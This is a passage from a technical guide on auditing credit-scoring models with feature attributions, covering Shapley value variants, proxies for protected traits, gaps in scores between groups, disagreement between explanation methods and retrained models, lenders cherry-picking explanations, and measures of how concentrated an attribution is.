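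If the lender replaces this model with f = 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, the applicant still scores 2, but the marginal attributions change from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1. The conditional attributions change only slightly, from 1.1 and 0.9 to 1 and 1. Across all applicants, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.97, so most decisions would probably stay the same. Marginal values show which formula the lender uses, while conditional values mostly show what information the score reflects.

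### The dispute over which version to use

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The inputs cause the output, and anyone can change one input without changing the others, even if the characteristics are correlated in the real world. Measuring an input's effect therefore requires breaking those correlations. This argument needs no assumptions about how income and neighbourhood affect each other, because it concerns only the algorithm's calculation.

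Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) take the opposite view in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They note that inputs in real data are rarely independent and warn that ignoring this can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. As Sarpong and Commey summarise the objection, the marginal version evaluates the model on input combinations that never occur in real data, which can give highly correlated inputs implausibly large attributions.

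Conditional values are harder to calculate because they require an estimate of how the inputs vary together. Aas and colleagues propose several ways to make this estimate. One assumes the inputs are jointly normal. Another keeps each input's own distribution and uses the normal distribution only to link them. A third gives more weight to training records that resemble the applicant on the inputs in S. This works well when S is small, so for larger sets they also combine it with one of the other methods.

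Both groups ran experiments that favoured their own version, but they defined the right answer differently. Aas and colleagues simulated a linear model with three correlated inputs and measured error against the true conditional values. They found that ordinary Kernel SHAP did worse than their methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues measured error against each coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, which is exactly the marginal value in a linear model. These experiments can show which software comes closest to a chosen target, but they can't show which target to choose.

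Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. Their Lending Club test, described earlier, favoured marginal values, but this was close to guaranteed, because marginal values in a logistic regression measure the same change in log-odds that the test recorded. Their gene experiment favoured conditional values, but they got similar results by training a model that spread its weight across correlated genes and then calculating marginal values. This took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

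In one experiment, a model was trained to predict deaths without using body mass index. When body mass index was included in the conditional calculation anyway, it received some of the attribution and the other inputs received less. Conditional attributions therefore depend on which inputs the auditor lists, even if the model stays the same.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* shows how this could affect a fairness audit. If a sensitive input has a perfect stand-in, the results depend on whether the auditor counts them as one input or two. Likewise, in the income example, if the data contain a second copy of neighbourhood income, the conditional attribution for income falls from 1.1 to 0.8 and each copy of neighbourhood income gets 0.6, even though the model still uses only income.

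The paper also discusses a proposal to average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. If income determines where people live, income gets 2 and neighbourhood income gets 0. If the neighbourhood determines income, income gets 0.2 and neighbourhood income gets 1.8. The auditor then has to defend a claim about cause and effect that can't be settled by examining the model.

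The same paper criticises marginal values for relying on impossible or very unlikely records. In its example, a model has a third input that always equals the product of the other two. Changing only one of the three creates a record unlike any the model has seen, so its output there may be arbitrary. In the income example, half the marginal draws give the applicant a neighbourhood with below-average income, which is true of only about one in 55,000 people with an income of 2. This doesn't distort the attributions when f = x₁, because the formula is the same everywhere. A boosted-tree model or neural network could produce strange outputs on such records, and these would affect its attributions.

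The problem with conditional values is worse in a refusal letter, because they could lead a lender to name neighbourhood income as a reason when the model ignores it, which Regulation B doesn't allow. Marginal values or Baseline Shapley are the better default for these letters. The auditor can reduce the number of unrealistic records they create by choosing reference applicants who resemble the refused person, or by grouping inputs.

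Conditional comparisons are more useful for measuring the information an input provides about default. Sudjianto and Burakov, in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give an example in which learning about an applicant's card accounts raises the estimated default probability from 10% to 20%. This multiplies the odds by 2.25, which adds 0.81 to the log-odds. They stress that this is not an adverse action reason.

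They also show that ordinary conditional Shapley values may not measure this information correctly, even for a perfect model, because these values average log-odds rather than probabilities. If half the people who match an applicant have log-odds of 0 and half have log-odds of 4, the average log-odds are 2. But their average default probability is 74%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

### Grouping inputs that belong together

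Some inputs can be calculated exactly from others. Card use, the share of a card's limit in use, is the balance divided by the limit. Suppose a refused applicant owes $4,000 on a $5,000 limit, so card use is 80%, and the baseline applicant owes $1,000 on a $10,000 limit, so card use is 10%. If the model takes all three numbers as inputs, Baseline Shapley runs it on eight combinations of the two applicants' values. The six that mix the two records are impossible, such as a $1,000 balance on a $10,000 limit but 80% card use.

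The attributions can then depend on how the developer wrote the formula. The example model contains the term 1.5u, which accounts for a difference of 1.05 between these two records, all of it attributed to card use. If the developer had written the term as 1.5 × balance/limit, every real applicant's score would stay the same, but 0.675 would be attributed to the balance and 0.375 to the limit. Treating the three inputs as one group gives 1.05 in both cases. Sudjianto and Burakov group them because changing one without the others creates a record that no applicant could have.

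*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups instead of single inputs, so that all the inputs in a group are included or left out together. This also greatly reduces the computation, since putting 50 inputs into five groups cuts the number of combinations by a factor of more than ten trillion.

The auditor can group inputs by meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other. The yes-or-no columns that record an applicant's occupation should also form a group, because switching them separately could give the applicant two occupations or none. However, large groups can hide important details. In a car insurance example, Jullum and colleagues put 13 inputs, including income, job category, gender and marital status, into a group called "personal information". An auditor looking for sex discrimination would need to separate gender from the rest.

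A group's Shapley value is not generally the sum of its members' values, as in the earlier example of a three-input joint effect. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two are equal if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent.

Joint effects across groups can break this equality, and so can correlation between groups when using conditional values. In the income example, the two copies of neighbourhood income get 0.6 each, a total of 1.2, but only 0.9 as a group. When the copies are separate inputs, at least one comes before income in two thirds of the orders and gets most of the credit. As a single group, they come before income in only half the orders. With marginal values, the copies get zero whether or not they are grouped.

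In simulations, Jullum and colleagues found that grouping inputs before calculating attributions gave different results from grouping them afterward, and that the differences grew as the correlation between groups increased. They also found large differences in a nonlinear model with independent inputs, but these probably reflect sampling error, because that model combined inputs only in pairs and both methods assign half of a pair's joint effect to each input's group.

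### Suppressor variables

An input can receive a nonzero attribution without being associated with the outcome. Suppose default depends on the card debt that people carry from month to month, which the lender can't see directly. The lender sees this month's purchases and the card balance, which is the carried debt plus those purchases. If purchases are unrelated to carried debt and to default, they can't predict default by themselves. But a good model still uses them, because subtracting them from the balance gives the carried debt.

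Suppose the risk score is the balance minus purchases, in thousands of dollars. The average person has a balance of 3 and purchases of 1, so the average score is 2. An applicant with a balance of 3 and no purchases scores 3. The applicant's balance is average, so its marginal attribution is 0, and purchases get the whole difference of 1 from the average score. If the amounts are jointly normal, the conditional attributions are 0.5 each. Someone reading either explanation could conclude that people who spend less are more likely to default, which is false. Buying more with the card wouldn't help the applicant either, because the balance would rise by the same amount and the score would stay at 3.

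Statisticians call an input like purchases a suppressor variable. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) showed mathematically that Integrated Gradients, LIME, and marginal and conditional Shapley values all give a suppressor a nonzero attribution in a simple two-input problem when the inputs are correlated. Looking only at the highest-ranked inputs doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input.

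Some other measures gave the suppressor zero, including the covariance between each input and the model's output. An auditor can make a similar check by comparing default rates across levels of the input. If the rates hardly differ, the input may be a suppressor. It may instead have an effect that appears only in combination with another input, so the auditor should repeat the comparison within groups of similar applicants.

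Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a large attribution for a protected trait doesn't necessarily mean that the model "uses" the trait to make its prediction, since it may only be removing variation related to the trait from other inputs. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may use age to interpret the reading.

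Attributions are not facts about borrowers, but that doesn't clear a lender whose model includes sex as an input. If changing the recorded sex changes the score, the model treats otherwise identical men and women differently, even if sex only helps it interpret their incomes.

### When race is not an input

Most lenders leave race out of their models. Its marginal attribution is then zero for everyone, whatever the model does with the other inputs, so a zero is not evidence that the model is neutral. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that removing a protected trait is ineffective when other inputs carry the same information. A single input, such as the name on a CV, can reveal the trait, as can a combination of inputs, such as someone's browsing history.

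In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) trained models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe without using sensitive traits. The disparate-impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by that of other applicants, was 0.67 for a logistic regression and 0.58 for a more accurate neural network.

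Conditional values can give race an attribution even when the model doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help detect bias, but the attribution is hard to interpret. Suppose the score is again just income, and the average income in one racial group is one standard deviation below the overall average. An applicant from this group with exactly that income scores −1. If the auditor adds race to the list of inputs, the conditional values are −0.5 each for income and race, even though anyone else with the same income would also score −1. The attribution shows that race and the score are related, which the auditor could find more easily by comparing average scores across racial groups.

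An auditor can start looking for proxies by trying to predict the protected trait from the model's inputs, both separately and together. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single inputs linked to a trait, from complex ones, which are sets of inputs. Testing inputs together is important because postcode and occupation, for example, might each predict race poorly but predict it much better in combination.

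The auditor then needs to find out whether the model uses this information. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) points out that a variable can be highly correlated with sex and still have no proxy power. For example, the model f = x₁ does not use neighbourhood income, however closely that income tracks a protected trait. Marginal attributions are useful for this step.

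An auditor may not be able to tell from a model's formula whether it discriminates. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves that when a perfect proxy exists, two decision processes can give the same results for every real person even though one is formally biased and uses the protected trait. For example, if everyone in a postcode belongs to one racial group and nobody elsewhere does, refusing applicants from that postcode has the same effect as refusing applicants from that group. Marginal attributions would assign the refusals to postcode under the first rule and to race under the second.

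### Splitting a score gap between groups

If two groups have different average scores, an auditor can use attributions to find out which inputs account for the gap. Everyone's attributions add up to their score minus the baseline score. If the baseline is the same for everyone, it cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's average from the other's:

average score of A − average score of B = Σᵢ (average φᵢ in A − average φᵢ in B)

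*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) uses Shapley values to explain the difference in a model's average output between groups. It also gives a version that compares people who match on chosen variables, such as the size of the loan they want.

Suppose half the applicants in group A have a full card and three inquiries but no late payments, and half the applicants in group B have four late payments but no card balance or inquiries. Everyone else has a clean record. The example model gives group A an average score of −1.5 and group B an average of −2.5, so group A looks riskier by 1. The lender declines half of group A and nobody in group B.

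| | Card use | Late payments | Inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, average attribution | 1.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Group B, average attribution | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Difference, clean-record baseline | 1.125 | −0.5 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Difference, full-card baseline | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

With the clean record as the baseline, card use widens the gap three times as much as inquiries do. If the baseline record has a full card but is otherwise clean, the two inputs contribute equally. The total stays the same, but a lender could make inquiries look minor by choosing the clean record. Late payments narrow the gap in both cases.

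Contributions in opposite directions can also cancel out and leave no gap. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) therefore tests whether the attributions themselves differ between groups, and calls such differences unequal treatment. These differences are worth investigating, but they aren't unequal treatment in the usual legal sense. In the example, the lender applies the same formula to everyone, and the attributions differ because the applicants' records differ.

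*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) adds a statistical test of whether an input contributes significantly to the gap. This helps when groups are small and a few unusual applicants could change the averages. The paper also calculates contributions using five allocation rules and labels an input "unfair" if most of them indicate that it is. Checking several rules is sensible, but the label is too strong because an input can contribute to a gap without being unfair.

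The decomposition can't show intent, because the numbers in the table would be the same whether the lender included inquiries because they predict default or because it knew they would count against group A. The decomposition also can't show why the groups' records differ. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) notes that such decompositions ignore possible causal relationships between inputs. If employers pay group A less, its members may borrow more on their cards, and the decomposition will attribute the resulting difference in scores to card use.

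The decomposition also does not show whether the lender has a good reason to use an input, which matters where disparate impact law applies. The auditor would need to test whether inquiries predict default, whether they do so equally well in both groups, and how much accuracy the model loses without them. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* points out that there is no statistical reason to keep an input that adds no explanatory power.

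The auditor should also look for alternative models. When Alcarva gave some training records more weight than others to reduce the disparity, the ratio rose from 0.67 to 0.85. AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks people who default above those who don't, fell by 1.1 points. A lender that could make a similar change would find it hard to defend the original gap as necessary for accuracy.

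## Checking whether methods and retrained models agree

Two audits of the same credit refusal can give different reasons even if neither contains a mistake. The auditors may have used different attribution methods, or the same method with different random samples. They may also have explained different models, for example because the lender retrained its model between the audits.

When attribution methods disagree, they are often measuring different things or dividing a joint effect differently, so the auditor has to decide which one fits the question. When repeated runs of the same method disagree, the estimates are too imprecise, and more computation should help. When attributions differ between models, both explanations may be right, because the models may use the inputs differently. An adverse action notice has to describe the model that made the decision, so another model's attributions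 can't show that the notice is wrong. Another model's attributions matter more for drawing conclusions about borrowers or judging whether the reasons will change the next time the lender retrains.

### Measures of agreement

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked inputs that two explanations have in common. Sign agreement is the share of inputs to which both explanations give the same sign. Rank correlation compares the whole order. Spearman's version is

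ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between input i's two ranks and n is the number of inputs. Kendall's version, τ, takes the number of pairs of inputs that both explanations put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. Both run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

With the clean record as the baseline, gradient times input attributes 4.5 to the example applicant's card use, 0 to late payments and 1.5 to inquiries. Integrated Gradients gives 2.5, 1 and 0.5 for the same features, and Baseline Shapley gives 2.25, 1 and 0.75.

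| Methods compared | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap | Sign agreement | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Gradient times input and Baseline Shapley | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows perfect rank agreement, but Baseline Shapley attributes 50% more to inquiries than Integrated Gradients does. If the applicant had five inquiries instead of three, the two methods would rank late payments and inquiries in opposite orders, and Spearman's correlation would fall to 0.5. Rank measures can stay the same despite a large difference in attribution values, then change sharply when a small difference alters the order.

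An auditor also has to compare overlap with chance. Two lists of k inputs chosen at random from n share k²/n inputs on average, which is a fraction k/n of each list. With three inputs, two random top-2 lists have an average overlap of 0.67, and the 0.5 in the table is the lowest possible value. With 30 inputs, two random lists of four would share about half an input on average, so sharing two would be well above chance.

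Two tools can compute identical attributions and still list different reasons for refusal, so the auditor should also check how each tool turns attributions into a list. When the example applicant was compared with the subprime lender's typical applicant, late payments had an attribution of 1 and inquiries had −0.5. A tool that sorts by absolute size would list inquiries as the second reason for refusal, even though they lowered the applicant's risk score in that comparison. A tool that keeps only positive contributions would leave inquiries out.

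### Different methods on one model

Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in a study that is now mainly of historical interest. They compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median Spearman correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, according to Sarpong and Commey.

In FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), companies and researchers used nine tools to pick the four main drivers of refusal for each of 3,000 credit card applicants. On a logistic regression with 44 inputs, two tools that picked the largest positive SHAP values agreed on an average of 2.4 of the four drivers, and two LIME tools agreed on 1.1. On a boosted-tree model and a neural network with 652 inputs, the averages fell to 1.8 and 0.3.

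Some of this disagreement was superficial, since two tools might choose slightly different measures of an applicant's card balance. When FinRegLab grouped the inputs into 14 categories, such as credit utilisation and severe delinquency, the averages for the complex models rose to 2.3 for the SHAP tools and 1.5 for LIME. But broad categories can make agreement almost automatic. With only four loan-product categories, all the tools together shared an average of 3.5 out of four. An auditor should therefore measure agreement on the categories the lender would name in a notice.

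A more recent credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), compared SHAP and LIME rankings for a combination of several models. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs but only one of their top three. The input LIME ranked first, whether the applicant owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. Someone who checked only the top-10 overlap of 0.8 would miss the disagreement most likely to affect a letter explaining a credit decision with four reasons.

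Sarpong and Commey suggest checking four things before treating such a difference as a real disagreement:

1. Do both methods explain the same output, using the same inputs or groups of inputs?
2. Do they use the same baseline and fill in absent inputs the same way?
3. How far is each result from one calculated with many more samples or steps?
4. If none of these explains the difference, report that the methods substantively disagree.

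In the example, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley pass the first three checks because both results are exact and explain the same score gap, so their disagreement about how to divide the joint effect is real. Gradient times input uses only the slope at the applicant's record, so its zero for late payments doesn't contradict the 1 from the other methods.

No method has done well enough on benchmarks to settle such disagreements. *AGOP-IxG* tested five methods on census and credit data by removing the inputs each method ranked highest, retraining the model and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. The methods' scores differed by about 0.007 on a base of 0.4, roughly as much as scores varied between random seeds. The paper's own method came last on the census data and third on the credit data. This test favours no method, but it provides little information about a deployed model, because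 retraining lets the remaining inputs compensate for those removed.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark that evaluated 17 methods on 20 metrics and found that the metrics conflicted. The 2026 paper concludes that a claim about stability should name the method it was measured with. For example, a lender that found stable results after testing only SHAP would report "stable SHAP values" rather than "stable explanations."

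### Repeated runs of one method

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same SHAP method five times on the same model and applicant, drawing 100 new reference records each time. For a transformer model trained on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset with ten inputs, the top-ranked input differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller datasets, including German Credit, each person's usual top input ranked first in about 96% of runs.

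Hwang and colleagues also measured the numerical distance between runs, and by this measure almost none of the comparisons showed notable disagreement. The rankings probably differed because several inputs had attributions of similar size, so small changes were enough to reorder them. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations sometimes varied more for confident predictions than for borderline ones.

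Replacing the random reference records with a fixed summary of the data, such as the centres of clusters of similar people, made repeated runs much more alike but moved them away from the result for the full training data. For a decision tree on the same credit data, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than the researchers' threshold in 89% of explanations based on cluster centres, compared with 6% of those based on random records.

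Saving the reference records makes the result reproducible but doesn't show that another sample would give the same result. If the top reasons often change from one sample to the next, a larger sample is the first thing to try.

An auditor can also use the variation between runs to judge other differences, such as those between methods. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures how much SHAP and LIME vary when only the random seed changes, and uses this as a noise floor. Suppose two runs of Kernel SHAP share three of their top four reasons on average. If Kernel SHAP and LIME also share three on average, the auditor has no evidence that the methods disagree.

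### Models that predict equally well

Suppose every past applicant either had no card balance, or had a full card and three inquiries. The example lender could then have ended up with this model instead:

g = −3 + 3u + 0.5·min(d, 2)

The model g gives every past applicant the same score as the original model, so testing accuracy on their records can't distinguish the two. The example applicant also scores 1 under both. But g ignores inquiries, so its Baseline Shapley values are 3 for card use, 1 for late payments and 0 for inquiries, compared with 2.25, 1 and 0.75 for the original model. A notice that lists inquiries as a reason would be accurate if the lender used the original model but false if it used g. The rank correlation between the two explanations is still 1, because both rank card use first, late payments second and inquiries last.

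Researchers have known about such rival models for years. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) warned against using one model's explanation to draw conclusions about the process that produced the data without first ruling out other good models. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) pointed out that a lender that regularly retrains its model could give inconsistent explanations for its loan decisions over time.

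*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that when models make the same predictions, how closely their explanations agree depends on the type of model. Across 24 datasets, the average rank correlation between SHAP explanations was 0.26 higher for two tree-based models than for a tree-based model and a linear one, and the difference was statistically significant in 23 of them. Sampling noise can't explain this, because Tree SHAP gave identical results in ten repeated runs, and with Kernel SHAP the variance between models was about 20 times the variance between runs. With LIME, the gap was only 0.08 on five datasets, probably because LIME fits a linear model to every prediction and so makes different models look more alike.

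A logistic regression trained to reproduce the decisions of a lender's boosted-tree model can match nearly all of them, and its explanations can still be wrong for the lender's model. These results are a good reason for auditors not to explain such a substitute instead, even when they can't get access to the lender's model.

Credit studies disagree about how much a score's main drivers depend on the choice of model. FinRegLab found that even the most similar pair, a boosted-tree model and a neural network, shared only 30% of their four main drivers for the same applicant when the tools selected drivers by largest positive SHAP value. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, five models shared an average of 86% of their top ten inputs, and two inputs, including loan size relative to income, were in every model's top three. The second study averaged attributions over 100 people, which hides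 individual differences, and a top ten leaves more room for overlap than a top four. Also, one model had refused all of FinRegLab's applicants, and some of the other models might have approved them. FinRegLab's comparison is closer to what an applicant would see in an adverse action notice.

Different attributions don't prove that two models work differently. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares only models that reach the same decision for the same person, and treats low agreement between their attributions as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that they reached it for different reasons. The auditor can get stronger evidence by running both models on changed inputs.

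### Correlated inputs and retraining

Retraining is most likely to reorder inputs that carry similar information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such inputs can at once be faithful to each model, stay stable across retraining and rank every input without ties.

Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio are so closely related that a model can rely more on either one without losing accuracy. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces a model that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that stays the same for both models is therefore wrong about one of them, unless it ranks the two features as tied.

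Retrained models can rank two correlated inputs consistently when one is clearly more important. In 50 boosted-tree models of breast cancer data, two inputs with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance swapped places in only 2% of comparisons, while two with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped in 48%. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. On German Credit, five retrained models often disagreed about whether the applicant's type of job or having a telephone mattered more.

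They also measured the instability from retraining separately from sampling noise. When they ran Kernel SHAP repeatedly on one neural network, 11% of the pairs of inputs had an unstable order, compared with 87% when they retrained the network. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining usually caused more disagreement than sampling on small datasets, while sampling caused more on large ones. The explanations of a lender with millions of records may therefore not be as unstable as those in a study of 569 tumours.

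Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, and suggest that lenders could use the resulting ranking to defend their adverse action reasons. The average is useful for learning which inputs tend to matter in models of this kind, but it is a poor basis for an adverse action notice. Regulation B requires the factors that the creditor actually considered, and only one of the models was used in the decision. Caraker and colleagues also claim that a compliance report citing income would be a "coin flip". Retraining might well have produced a different reason, but the cited reason can still be true of the model that the lender used.

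A lender that wants steadier reasons could instead deploy the average of the 25 models' log-odds. Shapley values are linear, so the average of an applicant's 25 attributions for each feature would equal the deployed model's attribution for that feature, if all 25 used the same baseline.

### What agreement can show

Agreement between independent calculations is good evidence against programming errors. If Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both assign late payments an attribution of exactly 1, the auditor has probably loaded the right record and baseline into both programs. Agreement is weaker evidence that the explanation is right, because methods that share an assumption can be wrong for the same reason.

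For example, if the baseline is the averaged record with two late payments, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both assign an attribution of 0 to the example applicant's late payments. Every measure of agreement equals 1, yet removing those payments would lower the score by 1. The two methods would also agree if the auditor had run both on last year's model.

The number of methods that agree therefore matters less than how differently they work. Three SHAP tools that use the same reference records are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and their agreement shouldn't outweigh the result of a single method that works differently. *MCIR* (2026) attributes the relatively high agreement between two of the methods it compares to their shared target, and reports agreement only as a description, not as a measure of correctness. FinRegLab similarly points out that it is undesirable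 for a good tool to agree with one that picks inputs at random.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

Disagreement also lets a lender justify a refusal with whichever defensible explanation suits it. Bordt and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that explanations calculated after a decision are unreliable when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) adds that if a method relies on random sampling, the lender may only need to run the software again to get a different explanation.

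Suppose the example lender wants inquiries to look unimportant. Instead of LIME's 1.2, it could report 0 by using Baseline Shapley, with the baseline set to the best-scoring record that, like the applicant's, has three inquiries. The lender could defend either figure, and an applicant who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the lender had a choice.

Even an auditor with full access may not notice that a provider has cherry-picked its explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that tell people which changes would reverse a decision. In one test, an imaginary provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked ten people found nothing wrong. Among 100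 people, eight had received a worse explanation than the stated rule would have given them. Feature attributions pose the same difficulty for auditors, because a reported result can be reproducible and still be one of many that the provider tried.

The best reply to Bordt and colleagues is to fix the explanation method and its settings before anyone sees the results. Hinns and colleagues likewise conclude that standard procedures and reproducibility are better safeguards than trying to detect selection afterwards. If a lender has to record its method, baseline, output and random seed before it refuses anyone, and use them for every applicant, it can't tailor the explanation to a particular complaint.

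This reply does not stop the lender from privately testing several methods and registering the one that makes it look best on average, or from choosing among equally accurate models. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) suggests that registering analysis plans in advance could help, if the plans cover the full range of models and settings that an automated search might try. A regulator that specified the method would leave the lender less room to choose a favorable one, though Regulation B currently accepts several. For an outside audit, the simplest protection is for the auditor to choose the method and calculate the attributions independently.

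### Deciding which conclusions to report

The audit specification should list every method, output and baseline that is acceptable for the question. The auditor can report a conclusion as a finding if it holds under all of them and the effect is larger than the variation between runs. If it holds under only some, the auditor should state which, and give a range instead of a single number, or a tie instead of a ranking. The auditor shouldn't drop a method because its results disagree with the others, or add methods until most of them give the preferred answer.

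The table applies this rule to the example applicant, using Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for the log-odds, and Baseline Shapley for the decision.

| Proposed conclusion | Does it hold? | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Card use contributed most, compared with a clean record | Yes, for both methods and both outputs | The finding, with the baseline named |
| Late payments added 1 to the log-odds, compared with a clean record | Yes, for both methods | The number |
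| Inquiries added 0.75, compared with a clean record | No, Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 | A range of 0.5 to 0.75, and the joint effect of 1.5 with card use |
| Late payments mattered more than inquiries | No, they tie when the output is the decision | No order between the two |
| Card use was the main reason for the refusal | No, it depends on which narrowly approved applicant is the baseline | No single main reason |

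Disagreement between retrained models belongs in a separate part of the report, because it doesn't affect whether the notice was accurate. If two correlated inputs often swap ranks after retraining, the auditor should report them as a group, along with their correlation and how often their order changed. The lender can then expect the reasons in its notices to change after the next update, even for applicants whose records stay the same.

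## Interpreting concentrated attributions

An attribution is concentrated when one or two inputs account for most of it. This may result from a sensible lending rule that depends on few inputs, but it may also result from a proxy or a broken data field. An auditor can use concentration to decide where to look first, but needs other checks to find the cause.

A high figure does support the modest conclusion that a short list of reasons leaves little out, relative to the chosen baseline. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, each applicant's top four inputs accounted for 72.3% of the total attribution on average, so a notice listing four reasons would omit more than a quarter of it.

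A large share of the attribution doesn't mean that an input could reverse the decision. For the example applicant, only card use could reverse it alone, but card use gets no attribution when the baseline is the narrowly approved applicant with a full card and one inquiry.

### Measures of concentration

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turn attributions into shares by ignoring their signs and dividing by the total:

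pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ|φⱼ|

The simplest measure is the largest share. Bhatt and colleagues use entropy instead:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one input has everything, and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n inputs have equal shares. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, use the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is

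G = 1 − 2·Σₖ p₍ₖ₎ (n − k + 0.5)/n

The effective number of inputs is

N = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

The effective number of inputs is easier to interpret than the Gini index or entropy. If two inputs have half the attribution each, the effective number is 2, however many other inputs the model has. As attribution becomes more concentrated, the Gini index rises, while entropy and the effective number fall.

| Method and baseline | Card use | Late payments | Inquiries | Entropy | Gini | Effective number |
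|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Integrated Gradients, zeros | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.33 | 2.13 |
| Baseline Shapley, zeros | 56% | 25% | 19% | 0.98 | 0.25 | 2.42 |
| Baseline Shapley, narrowly approved applicant | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 2.00 |

Gradient times input gives the most concentrated explanation, with an effective number of 1.6, but it is the least accurate method. Its explanation is so concentrated partly because it misses the late payments altogether. Similarly, *GANMEX* (2020) found that Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had a Gini index comparable to those of the top methods on image classifiers, but suggests that this may be because it wrongly hid some key features.

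The measures can also rank explanations differently. The second row is more concentrated than the fourth by largest share but less concentrated by effective number, and the two rows have the same Gini index. None of these measures identifies the leading inputs, which differ between the two rows.

The Gini index also depends on the number of inputs, including those the model never uses, which is a drawback for audits. Chalasani and colleagues give its maximum as 1, but their formula gives a maximum of 1 − 1/n for n inputs, or 0.67 for three. If the lender added 27 inputs that the model never used, the Gini index in the third row would rise from 0.25 to 0.93, while the entropy and effective number would stay the same.

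Some researchers calculate the effective number from entropy. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) raises 2 to the power of the entropy, measured in bits. For the third row, this gives 2.68 instead of 2.42, so an audit report should state which formula it uses.

Ignoring the signs of attributions can also mislead. When the example applicant was compared with a subprime lender's typical applicant, late payments had an attribution of 1 and inquiries had −0.5. Late payments therefore account for two thirds of the total absolute attribution, but their contribution is twice the 0.5 score gap. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that SHAP sometimes gives one of two highly correlated inputs a positive value and the other a negative value. Both inputs can then have large shares of the absolute attribution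 even though their contributions nearly cancel.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* notes that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match what people find complex. It also describes a measure based on performance, which is the smallest number of important inputs that must be kept for the model's expected loss to stay within a chosen tolerance. This measure is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it takes more work and depends on the tolerance.

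### Why one input can dominate

A high figure has at least six possible causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| A simple, sound rule | Compare the input with repayment on later loans, and measure the accuracy lost without it | It predicts default across different groups of applicants, and accuracy falls without it |
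| A dominant proxy | Predict the protected trait from the input, then retrain without the input | It predicts the trait well, and the score gap between groups shrinks without it |
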